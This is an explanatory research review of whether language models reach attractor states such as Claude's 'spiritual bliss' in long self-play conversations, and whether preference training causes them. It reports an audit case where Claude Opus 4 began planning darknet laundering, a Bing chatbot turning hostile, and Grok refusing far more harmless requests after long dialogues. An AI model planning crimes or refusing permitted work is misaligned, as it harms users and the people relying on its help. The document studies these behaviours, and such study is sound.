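# Do preference-trained language models settle into attractor states in long conversations?

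## What is an attractor state in a conversation, and what would count as evidence of one?

In a conversation with or between language models, an attractor state is a pattern of behaviour that conversations from different starting points reach, stay in, and return to after a disturbance. The term comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of what happens when the same rule is applied repeatedly. A forum post applied it to language models in 2022, because one model's answers kept returning to the same stock ending. Researchers have since used it for long conversations between models, which often end in one of a few odd patterns. Two copies of one model may trade farewells for dozens of turns or keep repeating the same sentence to each other. In the best-known case, Claude Opus 4's "spiritual bliss" state, they move from philosophy through gratitude to near-silence. One suspected cause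 is preference training, which shapes a model using judgments about which reply is better. Whether these endpoints are attractors and whether preference training produces them are separate, open questions.

### How a model produces a conversation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. Other software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model on the result, repeating this until the reply ends. The model's only input is this text, called its context.

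Temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token, so the same context should give the same continuation every time. At temperature 1, it draws at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, so a token that is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is only 10 times as likely at temperature 2.

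In a chat, the model computes each reply from the whole exchange so far, including its own earlier replies. A person usually supplies about half the turns, but when two copies of a model talk to each other (self-play), the model writes everything after the opening prompt. A tendency too slight to notice in a single reply can then compound over many turns. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the bliss state this way. The mechanism is plausible, and it would work whatever the origin of the tendency.

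### From base model to assistant

Development starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if continuing an exam paper. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) published the data and a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) for every stage. Its base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first and longest stage.

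Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example conversations in which an assistant replies the way the developers want, and the model learns to imitate them. SFT for the smaller Olmo 3 chat model used about 2.2 million examples from sources including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

In preference training, a person or another model judges which of two replies is better, and the language model learns to make replies like the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model first learns to predict these judgments, and the language model then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of replies. The Olmo 3 chat model's DPO training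 used about 260,000 pairs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. The model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code, the program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely, whether or not anyone likes the wording. In practice, the stages overlap. The reinforcement learning that Ettinger and colleagues used for their reasoning model also covered general chat, where there is often no right answer to check.

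### Attractors, basins and cycles

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The usual picture, given in the Santa Fe Institute's *attractor* entry, is a ball on a smooth landscape, rolling away from a hill and toward a basin.

One arithmetic rule takes a four-digit number whose digits are not all the same, arranges the digits in descending and then ascending order, and subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Repeating the rule on each result takes 8991 to 8082, 8532 and then 6174, where it stays because 7641 minus 1467 is 6174. Every such number reaches 6174 within seven steps. This makes 6174 a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and its basin is the set of all starting numbers that end there. After a change to 6175, the rule returns to 6174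 in seven steps. With two-digit numbers, the rule leads to a limit cycle, a fixed sequence of states that repeats: 09, 81, 63, 27, 45 and back to 09.

The number 0000 is also a fixed point, and 7777 reaches it in one step, but nearby numbers do not return to it. Change one digit, to 0001, and the sequence runs 0999, 8991, 8082, 8532, 6174. Definitions differ on whether such a state is an attractor. John Milnor, in *On the concept of attractor* (1985), requires only that a randomly chosen start have some positive chance of ending up in the state. On a simple count 0000 would qualify, since ten of the ten thousand possible starts lead to it. For conversations, a stricter definition that requires nearby states to return is more useful, because a loop that any stray remark would break is of little practical interest.

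Real systems also have noise, which in a conversation comes from sampling at temperatures above 0. Khona and Fiete note that noise can eventually drive a system out of an attractor, so they also use a looser definition in which the system tends to move toward certain states and then stays near them for a long time. A state that a system can leave, but usually only after a long time, is called metastable. For example, two models that say goodbye for two hundred turns and then take up a new subject were in a metastable state. An experiment that stopped at turn thirty would not show whether the state was metastable or permanent.

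The "state" of a conversation is also hard to define. Strictly, it is the whole context, so a conversation never returns to the same state as long as its context grows with every turn. Researchers therefore use a coarser description, such as the last message, its topic, or a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. Neuroscientists similarly describe a brain circuit by the firing of its cells and ignore the chemistry. Khona and Fiete accept this as long as the description is enough to predict what the circuit does next. The same condition matters for conversations, because almost any two of them end in the same state if the description is vague enough.

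Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by having models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for fifteen rounds. Each round depended only on the text from the previous round, so the text was the state. The models settled into alternating between two versions of the text, with small variations in wording, which is an approximate limit cycle of length two.

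### Four tests

Four tests, adapted from the criteria that Khona and Fiete set out for brain circuits, will serve for the rest of this subject:

1. Conversations that open differently end in the same pattern (convergence).
2. Once there, they stay there (persistence).
3. If someone alters a message or brings in a new topic, they come back (return).
4. The endpoint does not simply follow from the prompt (independence).

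The last of these matters most. Khona and Fiete argue that a circuit can occupy a small set of states, and recover quickly when pushed, merely because its input is simple. An attractor's states persist after the input that could explain them is gone. In a conversation, that input is the prompt. If two models are told to be endlessly courteous and they are, the prompt is enough to explain their behavior, so it isn't evidence of an attractor.

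Published experiments vary in how well they meet these tests. A 2026 forum post from the MATS research programme, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes thirty-turn conversations between copies of the same model. Each model was given five different openings and ended in roughly the same way every time. But all five openings were invitations to talk about anything ("Let's have an open conversation. Explore freely." is typical), so the starting points were nearly the same. In another conversation, GPT-5.2 started from the subject of climbing. The two copies ended up repeating "Grades are local", whereas after the open prompts they had kept designing protocols and frameworks. Whether those endings count as the same depends on how coarsely one describes them.

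One example fails the tests of persistence and convergence. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 announced that it had been a human facilitator all along. A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* asked whether this was really an attractor state, since the conversation was still changing when it hit the turn limit. The author replied that it had turned up only once.

Fewer studies test for return. Wang and colleagues edited 5% of the text after every round of paraphrasing and measured how closely each version resembled the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. The score was 0.77 without edits, 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and 0.62 when they swapped words around. A single direct paraphrase scores about 0.32 against its source, so the alternation survives steady interference. The score doesn't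 measure whether the text goes back to the same two versions or moves to a new pair, which a proper test of return would have to check.

Some evidence on independence from the prompt comes from the MATS author, who gave GPT-5.2 a system prompt that forbade frameworks, versioning, code and structured artefacts, and asked for natural talk. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 one copy was taking the other through a branching decision procedure. This is good evidence of a pull towards structure, since the prompt had forbidden it. When the author combined the prohibition with a request to talk about climbing, though, all three runs stayed on climbing, if in an oddly technical manner. By contrast, Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, says in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that he was surprised to see the bliss state appear after generic prompts, because he had expected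 it to need far more steering.

The question a researcher asks to detect an endpoint can also create one. A commenter on the forum post *Mapping LLM attractor states* warned that the post's clusters might reflect the wording of its question, and suggested repeating the exercise with a very different one, such as a request for a single word or image.

### What is not an attractor

Diversity collapse is a fall in the variety of a model's responses to the same prompt over many samples. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reports that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. This differs from an attractor state because there is only one prompt and one step, so there is no trajectory to converge. A model might give varied first replies and still always end in the same farewell, or give identical first replies and then take the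 conversation in different directions.

Degeneration is when a single text starts repeating itself or stops making sense. It can be how an attractor begins, but one garbled answer doesn't show that a conversation converges on a state or returns to it. Drift is gradual change over a conversation, and it need not lead anywhere in particular. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, moved significantly away from its assigned persona within eight rounds. This finding shows drift, but not whether the model was settling into a particular state.

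A constant personal style is the hardest of these to rule out. If a model writes bullet points at turn 1 and at turn 30, it will pass every test of persistence, and probably of return, even though its behavior never changed. A record of the model moving toward the state is evidence against this explanation. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate twenty controversial topics, in most cases for twenty turns. The averaged trajectories of the different models began in a shared region and then separated, each toward its own region, even when neutral discussants replaced the assigned supporter and opponent. That looks more like movement toward a state than a constant style. But the analysis treats the final turn as the endpoint, and the conversations may not have settled by then.

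### Two claims

The existence claim is that some models, in some settings, have endpoints that pass the four tests. The training claim is that preference training causes these endpoints. People often argue for both claims at once and tend to count evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

The claim that a particular endpoint is an attractor is easy to refute. It fails if very different openings lead to other endpoints, if longer runs move away from it, if the conversation takes up an inserted topic and never returns to it, or if rewording the system prompt makes it disappear. The general claim that attractors exist can only become less plausible gradually, as one candidate after another fails.

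Testing the training claim requires comparing the same model before and after preference training. If the base model or the SFT checkpoint reaches the same endpoints just as often in the same set-up, the claim is false, though a weaker claim that preference training determines what the endpoints look like could still be true. There is already reason for caution, because the MATS author ran Olmo checkpoints through the same experiment and found one from the SFT stage, before any preference training, at which every run ended up alternating between two messages repeated word for word.

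Such comparisons are now practical because some developers release a checkpoint after each training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes what models do with the information they represent, used three open families with these checkpoints (OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5). OLMo 2 has DPO before reinforcement learning and Apertus 1.5 has it after, so a change that follows DPO in both is hard to attribute to DPO's place in the sequence. One OLMo 3 line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. If an attractor appeared there, it would show that preference training is not necessary to produce one.

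Even so, a model from before preference training is not a completely clean baseline. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later training of their base model, so it has already learned from examples of assistant behavior. The SFT examples drawn from GPT-4 may carry some effects of GPT-4's own preference training. A base model also has not learned to take turns, so a researcher has to present the conversation as a transcript, and a comparison with a chat model then changes both the training and the format. Conversation experiments need a way to separate these two effects. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* separates format from trained weights in its reasoning models by running them a second time with the reasoning blanked out.

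### Where the idea came from

Two forum posts gave the subject much of its early vocabulary. They are about models that were replaced long ago, but the posts' mistakes are still relevant.

Conjecture's 2022 post defined attractors as states that "generated trajectories reliably converge to despite perturbations to the initial state". The author asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, and it repeatedly answered that there is no one answer. The author then edited the reply partway through, in one case adding that some people "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", and let the model continue at temperature 0. The model still closed with the same sentence, word for word, saying that it is up to the individual to decide. One version avoided this ending only after further edits. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it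 reached a new answer. The author had found no corresponding attractors in the base model davinci. The experiment did test whether the model returns to the same state after being perturbed, but only within single answers to one question, not across a conversation.

The post's original title named RLHF as the cause. A correction was later added at the top, after several credible sources told the author that text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF. OpenAI had described its method only as similar but slightly different, using the same human feedback data. According to a footnote, davinci was probably not the base model for text-davinci-002 either, so the before-and-after comparison probably started from the wrong model. The observations still stand, and one of the post's anecdotes did involve RLHF. In it, an OpenAI model was over-trained to produce positive sentiment, and its stories all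 ended up at a wedding party.

In March 2023 *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* applied the idea to characters. It proposed that training a chatbot to have a desirable trait makes the opposite character, the "waluigi", easier to bring out, and conjectured that waluigis are attractor states. It argued that a rude character may be polite for a while but a polite one is never rude, so a single rude line shows that the model is playing the rude character, while no number of polite lines can rule that character out. The main evidence was a set of transcripts in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile and stayed that way. The post also cited the mode-collapse work as a sign that RLHF strengthens attractors, but a commenter pointed out that the models in that work had not been trained with RLHF.

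Other commenters disputed the mathematics. Suppose the polite character always writes A, and the hidden rude one writes A or B with equal chance. Each A then doubles the odds in favour of the polite character, and if the two start out equally likely, the chance of ever seeing a B levels off at one half. A defender replied that a model with a limited context cannot accumulate evidence indefinitely. If only the last ten letters count, the rude character's probability never falls below 1 in 1,025, so the switch must eventually happen. The post's author conceded that "attractor" might be the wrong technical word and that the switch was not inevitable, since a conversation could first enter another near-permanent state, such as repeating the same word forever.

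## What happens when two models talk to each other for a long time?

In the usual experiment, a program gives two copies of a model the same short prompt and stops their conversation after a fixed number of turns, often thirty. Researchers have now done this with more than a dozen released models. Most models' conversations end up following a recognisable pattern, which differs between models and sometimes between two versions of the same model.

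### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new Claude model, reporting the tests it ran before release. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the bliss state in a chapter on whether Opus 4 might have a welfare of its own. Staff had two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other, starting from prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. The tone was always warm and enthusiastic. Some pairs also wrote stories together or discussed how AIs communicate with each other.

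The conversations then moved from philosophy to gratitude, and then to something more like a religious service. In a transcript that Anthropic calls representative, the copies begin by comparing how they handle ambiguity. Midway through, one writes that the other's description "brings tears to metaphorical eyes". Near the end they exchange "Namaste" and folded-hands emoji, followed by stage directions such as "[Perfect stillness]". Other pairs used Sanskrit or sent blank space. Most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by turn 30. The copies often drew on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never mentioned a god or any other supernatural being.

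Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all 200, on average 96 times, or about three times a turn. "Dance" and "eternal" each appeared in at least 99% of them, on average 60 and 54 times. Emoji use varied much more. The most common emoji, a dizzy star, appeared in 65.5% of the conversations, and folded hands appeared in 42.5%. A blue spiral appeared in only 16.5%, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, which Anthropic notes is not a typo. The average was 15 spirals per conversation, or about 3,000 in total, so that one conversation contained about nine-tenths of them.

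The word counts are therefore better evidence of a common pattern than the emoji averages, which a few extreme conversations can dominate. Neither measure shows whether conversations change over time, since a pair that mentioned consciousness at a constant rate could produce the same total as a pair that turned to it gradually. The evidence that conversations progress from one phase to the next is Anthropic's reading of the transcripts. Anthropic gives a percentage for the philosophical phase but only the word "most" for the spiritual one.

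### Later versions of Claude

Anthropic repeated the test for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. It ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, using different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context", and classified each conversation by its main topic and how it ended. The table gives each model's most common topic and a characteristic ending. A dash means that Anthropic's text gives no figure.

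| Model | Main topic | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | consciousness (72%) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | consciousness | spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | exchanges of single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | uncertainty (50%) | circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

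Consciousness was the main topic in fewer than 5% of conversations for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the bliss ending did not appear from the 4.5 generation onward. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent. In one of its conversations, the copies discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine or performed, wrote a sonnet about it, and then tried to finish. One copy promised the other the last word, and the other thanked it and said this would be the last word, but another message followed with a turtle emoji.

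The prompts were of the same kind throughout, yet the topic and the ending both changed from one model generation to the next, so something Anthropic changed between versions must be responsible. It could be the base model, any stage of post-training, or the data used in either.

No ending in the table accounts for more than two-thirds of a model's conversations. Either each model has several attractors, or many conversations had not settled by turn 30. The percentages depend heavily on what Anthropic counted. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of the card, puts consciousness at about 35% for Opus 4, judging by the bar chart. The earlier card reported that 90 to 100% of the same model's conversations explored the subject. Both figures can be right, because a conversation can explore consciousness at some length and still be mainly about something else.

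Emoji use varied even more widely. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview 37 and Opus 4.5 0.2. The models also favoured different emoji, such as stars and infinity signs for the older ones and waves, seedlings and moons for Mythos Preview. Anthropic regards such habits as signs of distinct "personalities", but is unsure whether they are more than trained tendencies of style. A constant habit, such as preferring seedlings to stars, could be mistaken for an attractor. The loss of direction is better evidence of an attractor because it involves a change. Some pairs of copies began by inventing a small task, but within a few turns they had drifted away from it and were either trying to leave or repeating themselves.

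Later cards no longer have a separate section on the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a long welfare chapter with sections on interviews, task preferences and apparent distress, but none on self-play. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also have no section on self-play.

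### GPT-5.2, Grok and long goodbyes

The MATS author tested models from several companies, giving each the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and the five open invitations. Each model had one thirty-turn conversation per invitation, so its pattern is based on far fewer conversations than Anthropic's, but the differences between models are easy to see.

When two copies of GPT-5.2 talk to each other for a long time, they build systems. In one conversation, they kept revising a "Growth Contract", a career-planning procedure with version numbers and a gate for each draft to pass. They needed somebody's job function, field and constraints to go further, so each asked the other for these details, and one replied that it had no job. Eventually the other chose "engineering" and proposed a set of projects, starting with a better way for customers to recover their accounts.

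xAI's Grok tended to escalate into invented jargon, which the author called "word salad". Models also got stuck saying goodbye. For one model, goodbyes took up 30 to 50% of the turns, shrinking from paragraphs to sentences, single words, punctuation marks and finally "[Complete.]". The author thought Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than most, but it also had trouble ending conversations. Two copies agreed that they had reached the natural end and exchanged four empty messages, and then one remarked that exchanging silence was just the final form of the loop. The other agreed that even the silence had become "a bit", and they went back to saying goodbye.

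In a mixed-play conversation, the author paired Claude Sonnet with Grok. The two models invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant in its honour, and composed a message meant to spread the idea to any other AI that read it. Claude then stopped to say that they were only iterating on their own outputs. Grok agreed, but they carried on and finished by sending each other the same row of two squares and a wave. A model can evidently describe a loop accurately without leaving it. The pairing is also relevant to the idea that each model has its own attractor, because the ending combined Grok's escalating vocabulary with the wordless close familiar from Claude.

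### Sixty-message dialogues with seven models

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) made the widest comparison across companies. They tested seven models from six companies, running five dialogues between two copies of each model. Each dialogue began with "Hello!" and had 60 messages, 30 from each copy. In the prompt, they told each copy that it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent and was free to explore anything "that calls to you".

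The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each finished transcript and assign it one of six ordered phases, from "initialization" through gratitude to "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression". The last two phases count as bliss. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated overlapping stretches of 14 messages to trace how each dialogue developed. Terse, repetitive messages are typical of both the final phase and conversations that are merely winding down, so the researchers accepted a verdict of phase six only if the dialogue had already spent some time in phase four or above.

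By this measure, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached bliss within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. Bliss is therefore not limited to Anthropic's models, and the tendency toward it varies among them.

The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding of no bliss endings from the 4.5 generation onward, most likely because the two groups counted different things. Anthropic's category covers exuberant endings, with affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. The sample dialogue from Sonnet 4.5 ends with phrases like "In peaceful silence and deep recognition", which fit the phase scale much better than Anthropic's category. The two groups also used different prompts and conversation lengths. If bliss means any contemplative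 ending, it probably persisted in Claude longer than Anthropic's figures suggest.

A bigger weakness of the phase scale is that it only measures progress toward bliss. In Grok 4.3's sample dialogue, the copies became absorbed in a made-up lawsuit about a flood. Message after message began "Let's stay inside the flood docket and watch" and went on to the next hearing, order or appeal. The judge put this in phase one, initialization, though it looks at least as much like an attractor as the spiritual dialogues do. GPT-4.1 nano's copies had developed a myth about a "First Weaver" and ended up offering each other help with turning it into a PDF, which the judge rated as phase four, gratitude. The figure of four models in seven covers only one kind of ending, and the other three models may have endings of their own.

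Lopez-Sola and colleagues also plotted how fast the phase was changing against the phase itself. The rate fell toward zero in the top two phases, as it should near a stable point. Some of that slowing comes from the scale, which stops at six, so a dialogue at the top can't go any higher. But this ceiling can't explain why the dialogues stayed in the top phases when they could have fallen back.

The researchers also analyzed the dialogues without relying on the judge. They turned each message into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then looked for the directions along which the messages varied most. Dialogues by the same model started in one shared region and ended in another, although individual dialogues by Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano took different routes. The second-largest direction of variation separated the bliss dialogues from the rest. The researchers conclude that the attractor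 reflects "the dynamics of dialogue itself" rather than a particular model or prompt. That is hard to accept because the same direction also separated the models from one another, and model identity accounted for 72% of the variation along it from turn 20 onward.

### Are models safer after reaching bliss?

The same paper tested how these dialogues affect safety, using each finished dialogue as context for 300 harmful requests from six fields, including biology and chemistry. Another model judged whether the answers were safe. Surprisingly, the share of safe answers rose in all five models that had room to improve, with a large gain for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, a modest one for Grok and a marginal one for GPT-4.1 nano. The gain was larger after dialogues that had reached bliss than after those that had not.

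But the bliss dialogues came mainly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the others mainly from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano, so the gain could come from any difference between these two groups of models. Separating the effect of bliss from the effect of the model would require bliss and non-bliss dialogues from the same model. The researchers tried something close to this with DeepSeek, and a dialogue about arithmetic, which never reached bliss, also made harmful requests less likely to succeed. They suggest that much of the effect may come from a long, settled conversation of any kind. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that the bliss attractor "engendered the most aligned responses overall".

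Gemini and DeepSeek refused no more harmless requests after a dialogue than before it, so their gain did not come simply from refusing everything. Grok, however, refused about six times as many harmless requests after a dialogue, whether or not the dialogue had reached bliss.

### Do different openings lead to the same ending?

Nearly all these conversations had similar, open-ended prompts. The fact that their endings were similar shows that they are not accidents of sampling, but it is weak evidence about the size of the basin of attraction, meaning the range of starting points that lead to the same ending.

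The best evidence that models can reach the bliss state from many starting points comes from Anthropic's safety audits of Opus 4, in which an automated procedure gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these interactions reached the bliss state within 50 turns, and Anthropic saw no other comparable state. In one case, an auditor tried to elicit dangerous reward-seeking behaviour, and Opus 4 began by planning darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering. Midway through, it explained that the system had only wanted them to grow. It finished with the characters for "one", "nothing" and "emptiness" and the line "The gateless gate stands open."

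A conversation that moves from money laundering to Zen is what we would expect if bliss were an attractor. The other 87% of interactions are harder to interpret. They may have been moving toward bliss too slowly to reach it by turn 50, or they may have been in a different basin. Only longer runs could show which. At the least, models are far less likely to reach bliss when they have a task.

The most direct comparison uses DeepSeek V4 Flash. All five dialogues that opened with "Hello!" reached bliss. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran three more with the same prompt but an arithmetic problem as the first message, and none reached bliss. If the opening made no difference, there would be a 1 in 56 chance that the three failures among these eight dialogues were exactly the arithmetic ones. Two further dialogues, in which the prompt cast the copies as tax accountants (one pair honest, the other helping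 clients evade tax), did not reach bliss either. This is a small sample from one model, but it shows that conversations do not all reach the same state within 60 messages.

The MATS variations give mixed evidence. In the GPT-5.2 conversation that began with climbing, each copy offered the other coaching and asked about its level and goals. They ended up repeating a line about grades that they had been polishing for someone else to use. The content was new, but the copies were still drafting something useful for an absent user, as in the open conversations.

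The author also asked one copy to play a human user, expecting this to restore normal conversation. Grok played a bored office worker who wanted help with pivot tables, but several turns later both copies were writing in capitals about fantasy football, a video-game boss, beer and synthwave. The Claude copy playing the user kept saying goodbye without leaving, and the conversation even included a line in which "the laptop closes". Both models kept some of their earlier behavior despite the change of roles, though Grok kept the escalation but not the subject.

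In another variation, the author used prompts adapted from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, to have several agents talk in a thread. After turn 20, the agents running on Claude were discussing the cosmos becoming aware of itself, and they kept repeating the phrase "one late-night conversation at a time". This is the third setting in which some version of Claude drifted toward the topic of consciousness, after the open conversations and the audits, and it had more than two speakers. However, each of these variations rests on one or a few transcripts, which can help identify candidate attractor states but are poor evidence of how often a model reaches them.

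### How long do the endings last?

There is better evidence for persistence than for convergence, but only up to the length of the experiments. In the 60-message *Worldviews* dialogues, the four models that reached a bliss state did so in the first half and stayed there through the second, so the state lasted at least 30 messages. Nobody ran the conversations for the hundreds of turns needed to tell a permanent state from a metastable one.

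How Anthropic's conversations end also depends on whether the copies can end them. When Anthropic let copies of Opus 4 stop at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, as they do without that option, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, emoji or silence began. That later stage therefore depends on a program that keeps prompting the copies after they would have stopped.

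Several of the other endings also seem to occur because the model has to reply after the conversation is over. This might be why Mythos Preview keeps talking about being unable to conclude, Opus 4.6 sends single emoji, and Opus 4.5 sends nothing. An exit option would be simple to add to any such experiment, and without one a researcher can easily mistake a limit of the set-up for a preference of the model. The constraint does not explain every case, though. GPT-5.2 shows no sign of trying to finish, and in the safety audits Opus 4 reached bliss while it still had a task to do.

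### Can the prompt explain the ending?

None of the prompts mentions religion, gratitude or governance procedures. The MATS author gave every model the same system prompt, and their conversations still ended differently, so the prompt's wording alone cannot explain the differences.

The prompt may still account for part of each ending. Two copies told to be helpful assistants are likely to keep offering help, as GPT-5.2 did with its unwanted career plan. The *Worldviews* prompt asks two AI agents to "engage authentically" and pursue what calls to them, which is close to an invitation to talk about inner life. Lopez-Sola and colleagues checked the prompt's effect on survey answers about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive. The answers moved somewhat when the models saw only the prompt, and further when they had the whole dialogue in context. The dialogue therefore adds something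 beyond its prompt, at least to the models' stated beliefs. Checking the endings in a similar way would mean repeating the dialogues with a plain, practical prompt.

Forbidding a model's usual ending is a harder test, and GPT-5.2 partly passed it. The MATS author banned frameworks and structured artefacts. The copies began by discussing why busy days can feel oddly alike, but by the last turn they were dictating rules for writing a rough first paragraph: how to begin, which hedging words to avoid, what to underline, and when to save the file and walk away. Together these rules amount to a framework, even though none of them is one individually. The author wrote the bans for GPT-5.2's habits, and there is no equivalent test in which Claude is told not to be spiritual or say goodbye.

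### Does a disturbed conversation come back?

No one has tested whether any of these conversations would return to its settled state after being disturbed. Testing this would require waiting until two copies of a model had settled, replacing a message or inserting a new topic, and letting them continue long enough to see where they went. An undisturbed copy of the same conversation would serve as the control.

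Some of the experiments came close. When Claude pointed out the loop to Grok, and when Opus 4.5 commented on the silence, the conversation briefly changed subject and then went back to what it had been doing. But the models made those remarks themselves, about the state they were in, so the remarks were mild disturbances and possibly part of the pattern.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues went further, though unintentionally, because their surveys and harmful requests abruptly changed the subject after 60 messages. The earlier conversation clearly still affected the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions of a worldview survey when it had no dialogue in context, but declined all 42 when it did, saying that the conversation had established how little it could know about itself. However, each question received only one reply before the run stopped, so it is unknown whether the two copies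 would have taken up the new subject or returned to the old one.

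## Why do language models repeat themselves, even without preference training?

Conversations between two copies of a model sometimes end in a loop, such as an exchange of identical farewells. Language models produced loops like these before preference training was common, and models trained only to predict text still do. A loop alone is therefore not evidence that preference training caused it.

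### Loops in GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 was a base model trained on web pages. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had a version with 762 million parameters continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding (sampling at temperature 0), 74% of the continuations were repetitive. At temperature 1, only 0.22% were, compared with 0.28% of human-written texts.

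The loops therefore depended on how the software picked tokens as well as on the model. At temperature 1, though, the text often stopped making sense. One story about stranded whales came to include a "umidauda migration". Holtzman and colleagues proposed drawing only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. This kept repetition at 0.36% and the text mostly coherent. But a common setting at the time, which drew from only the 40 likeliest tokens at a temperature of 0.7, raised repetition to 9%. Training that concentrates probability on fewer tokens could have a similar effect. Preference training might then make loops more common without being their original cause.

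The most likely text is repetitive, though people rarely write that way. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps moving to less predictable, more informative words. A program that always picks the most predictable word doesn't do this.

### Each repetition makes the next more likely

The same researchers noticed that the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated, even if the phrase was a random string. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement systematically. They used a 750-million-parameter model trained only to predict Wikipedia text. They gave it a sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of each word at each repetition. With "I love oranges", for example, they could measure how much likelier "oranges" became after "I love" when the sentence had already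 appeared once, twice or fifty times.

A single earlier appearance of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its words. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. This happened with sentences from books and Wikipedia, and with strings of random words. Probabilities rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so a model's own output is especially prone to repetition.

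Self-reinforcement explains why a loop lasts. The chance of sampling a word that breaks the loop is much smaller after twenty repetitions than after one. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling prevents loops largely by interrupting them before the probability of repetition has built up.

The cause of the effect is harder to establish. In the Wikipedia text, only 0.02% of sentences directly repeat the one before, so the model had hardly any loops to imitate. Yet Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training data and degeneration in its output. Degeneration fell sharply when they kept the model from attending to some of the repeated words during training. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that taught it to make each repetition less likely than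 the last. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicated four-word sequences fell from 44% to 22%, compared with about 1% in human text. Both results trace the problem to the training in predicting text that every language model goes through.

### Weaker models repeat and stronger ones invent

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when they run out of knowledge. They wrote 95 prompts that each required a list of 25 items when no more than 15 existed, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. They classified each item the models listed as correct, repeated or invented.

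Their main comparison used Pythia, a family of base models that come in eight sizes and share the same training data. The smaller models mostly repeated items they had already listed. The larger ones repeated less and gave more correct items, but they also invented more. For prompts about people who did not exist, invented items rose from about 15% in models below a billion parameters to over 30% in the larger ones. Longer pretraining caused the same shift from repetition to invention, as did instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception because it often stopped early or changed the subject.

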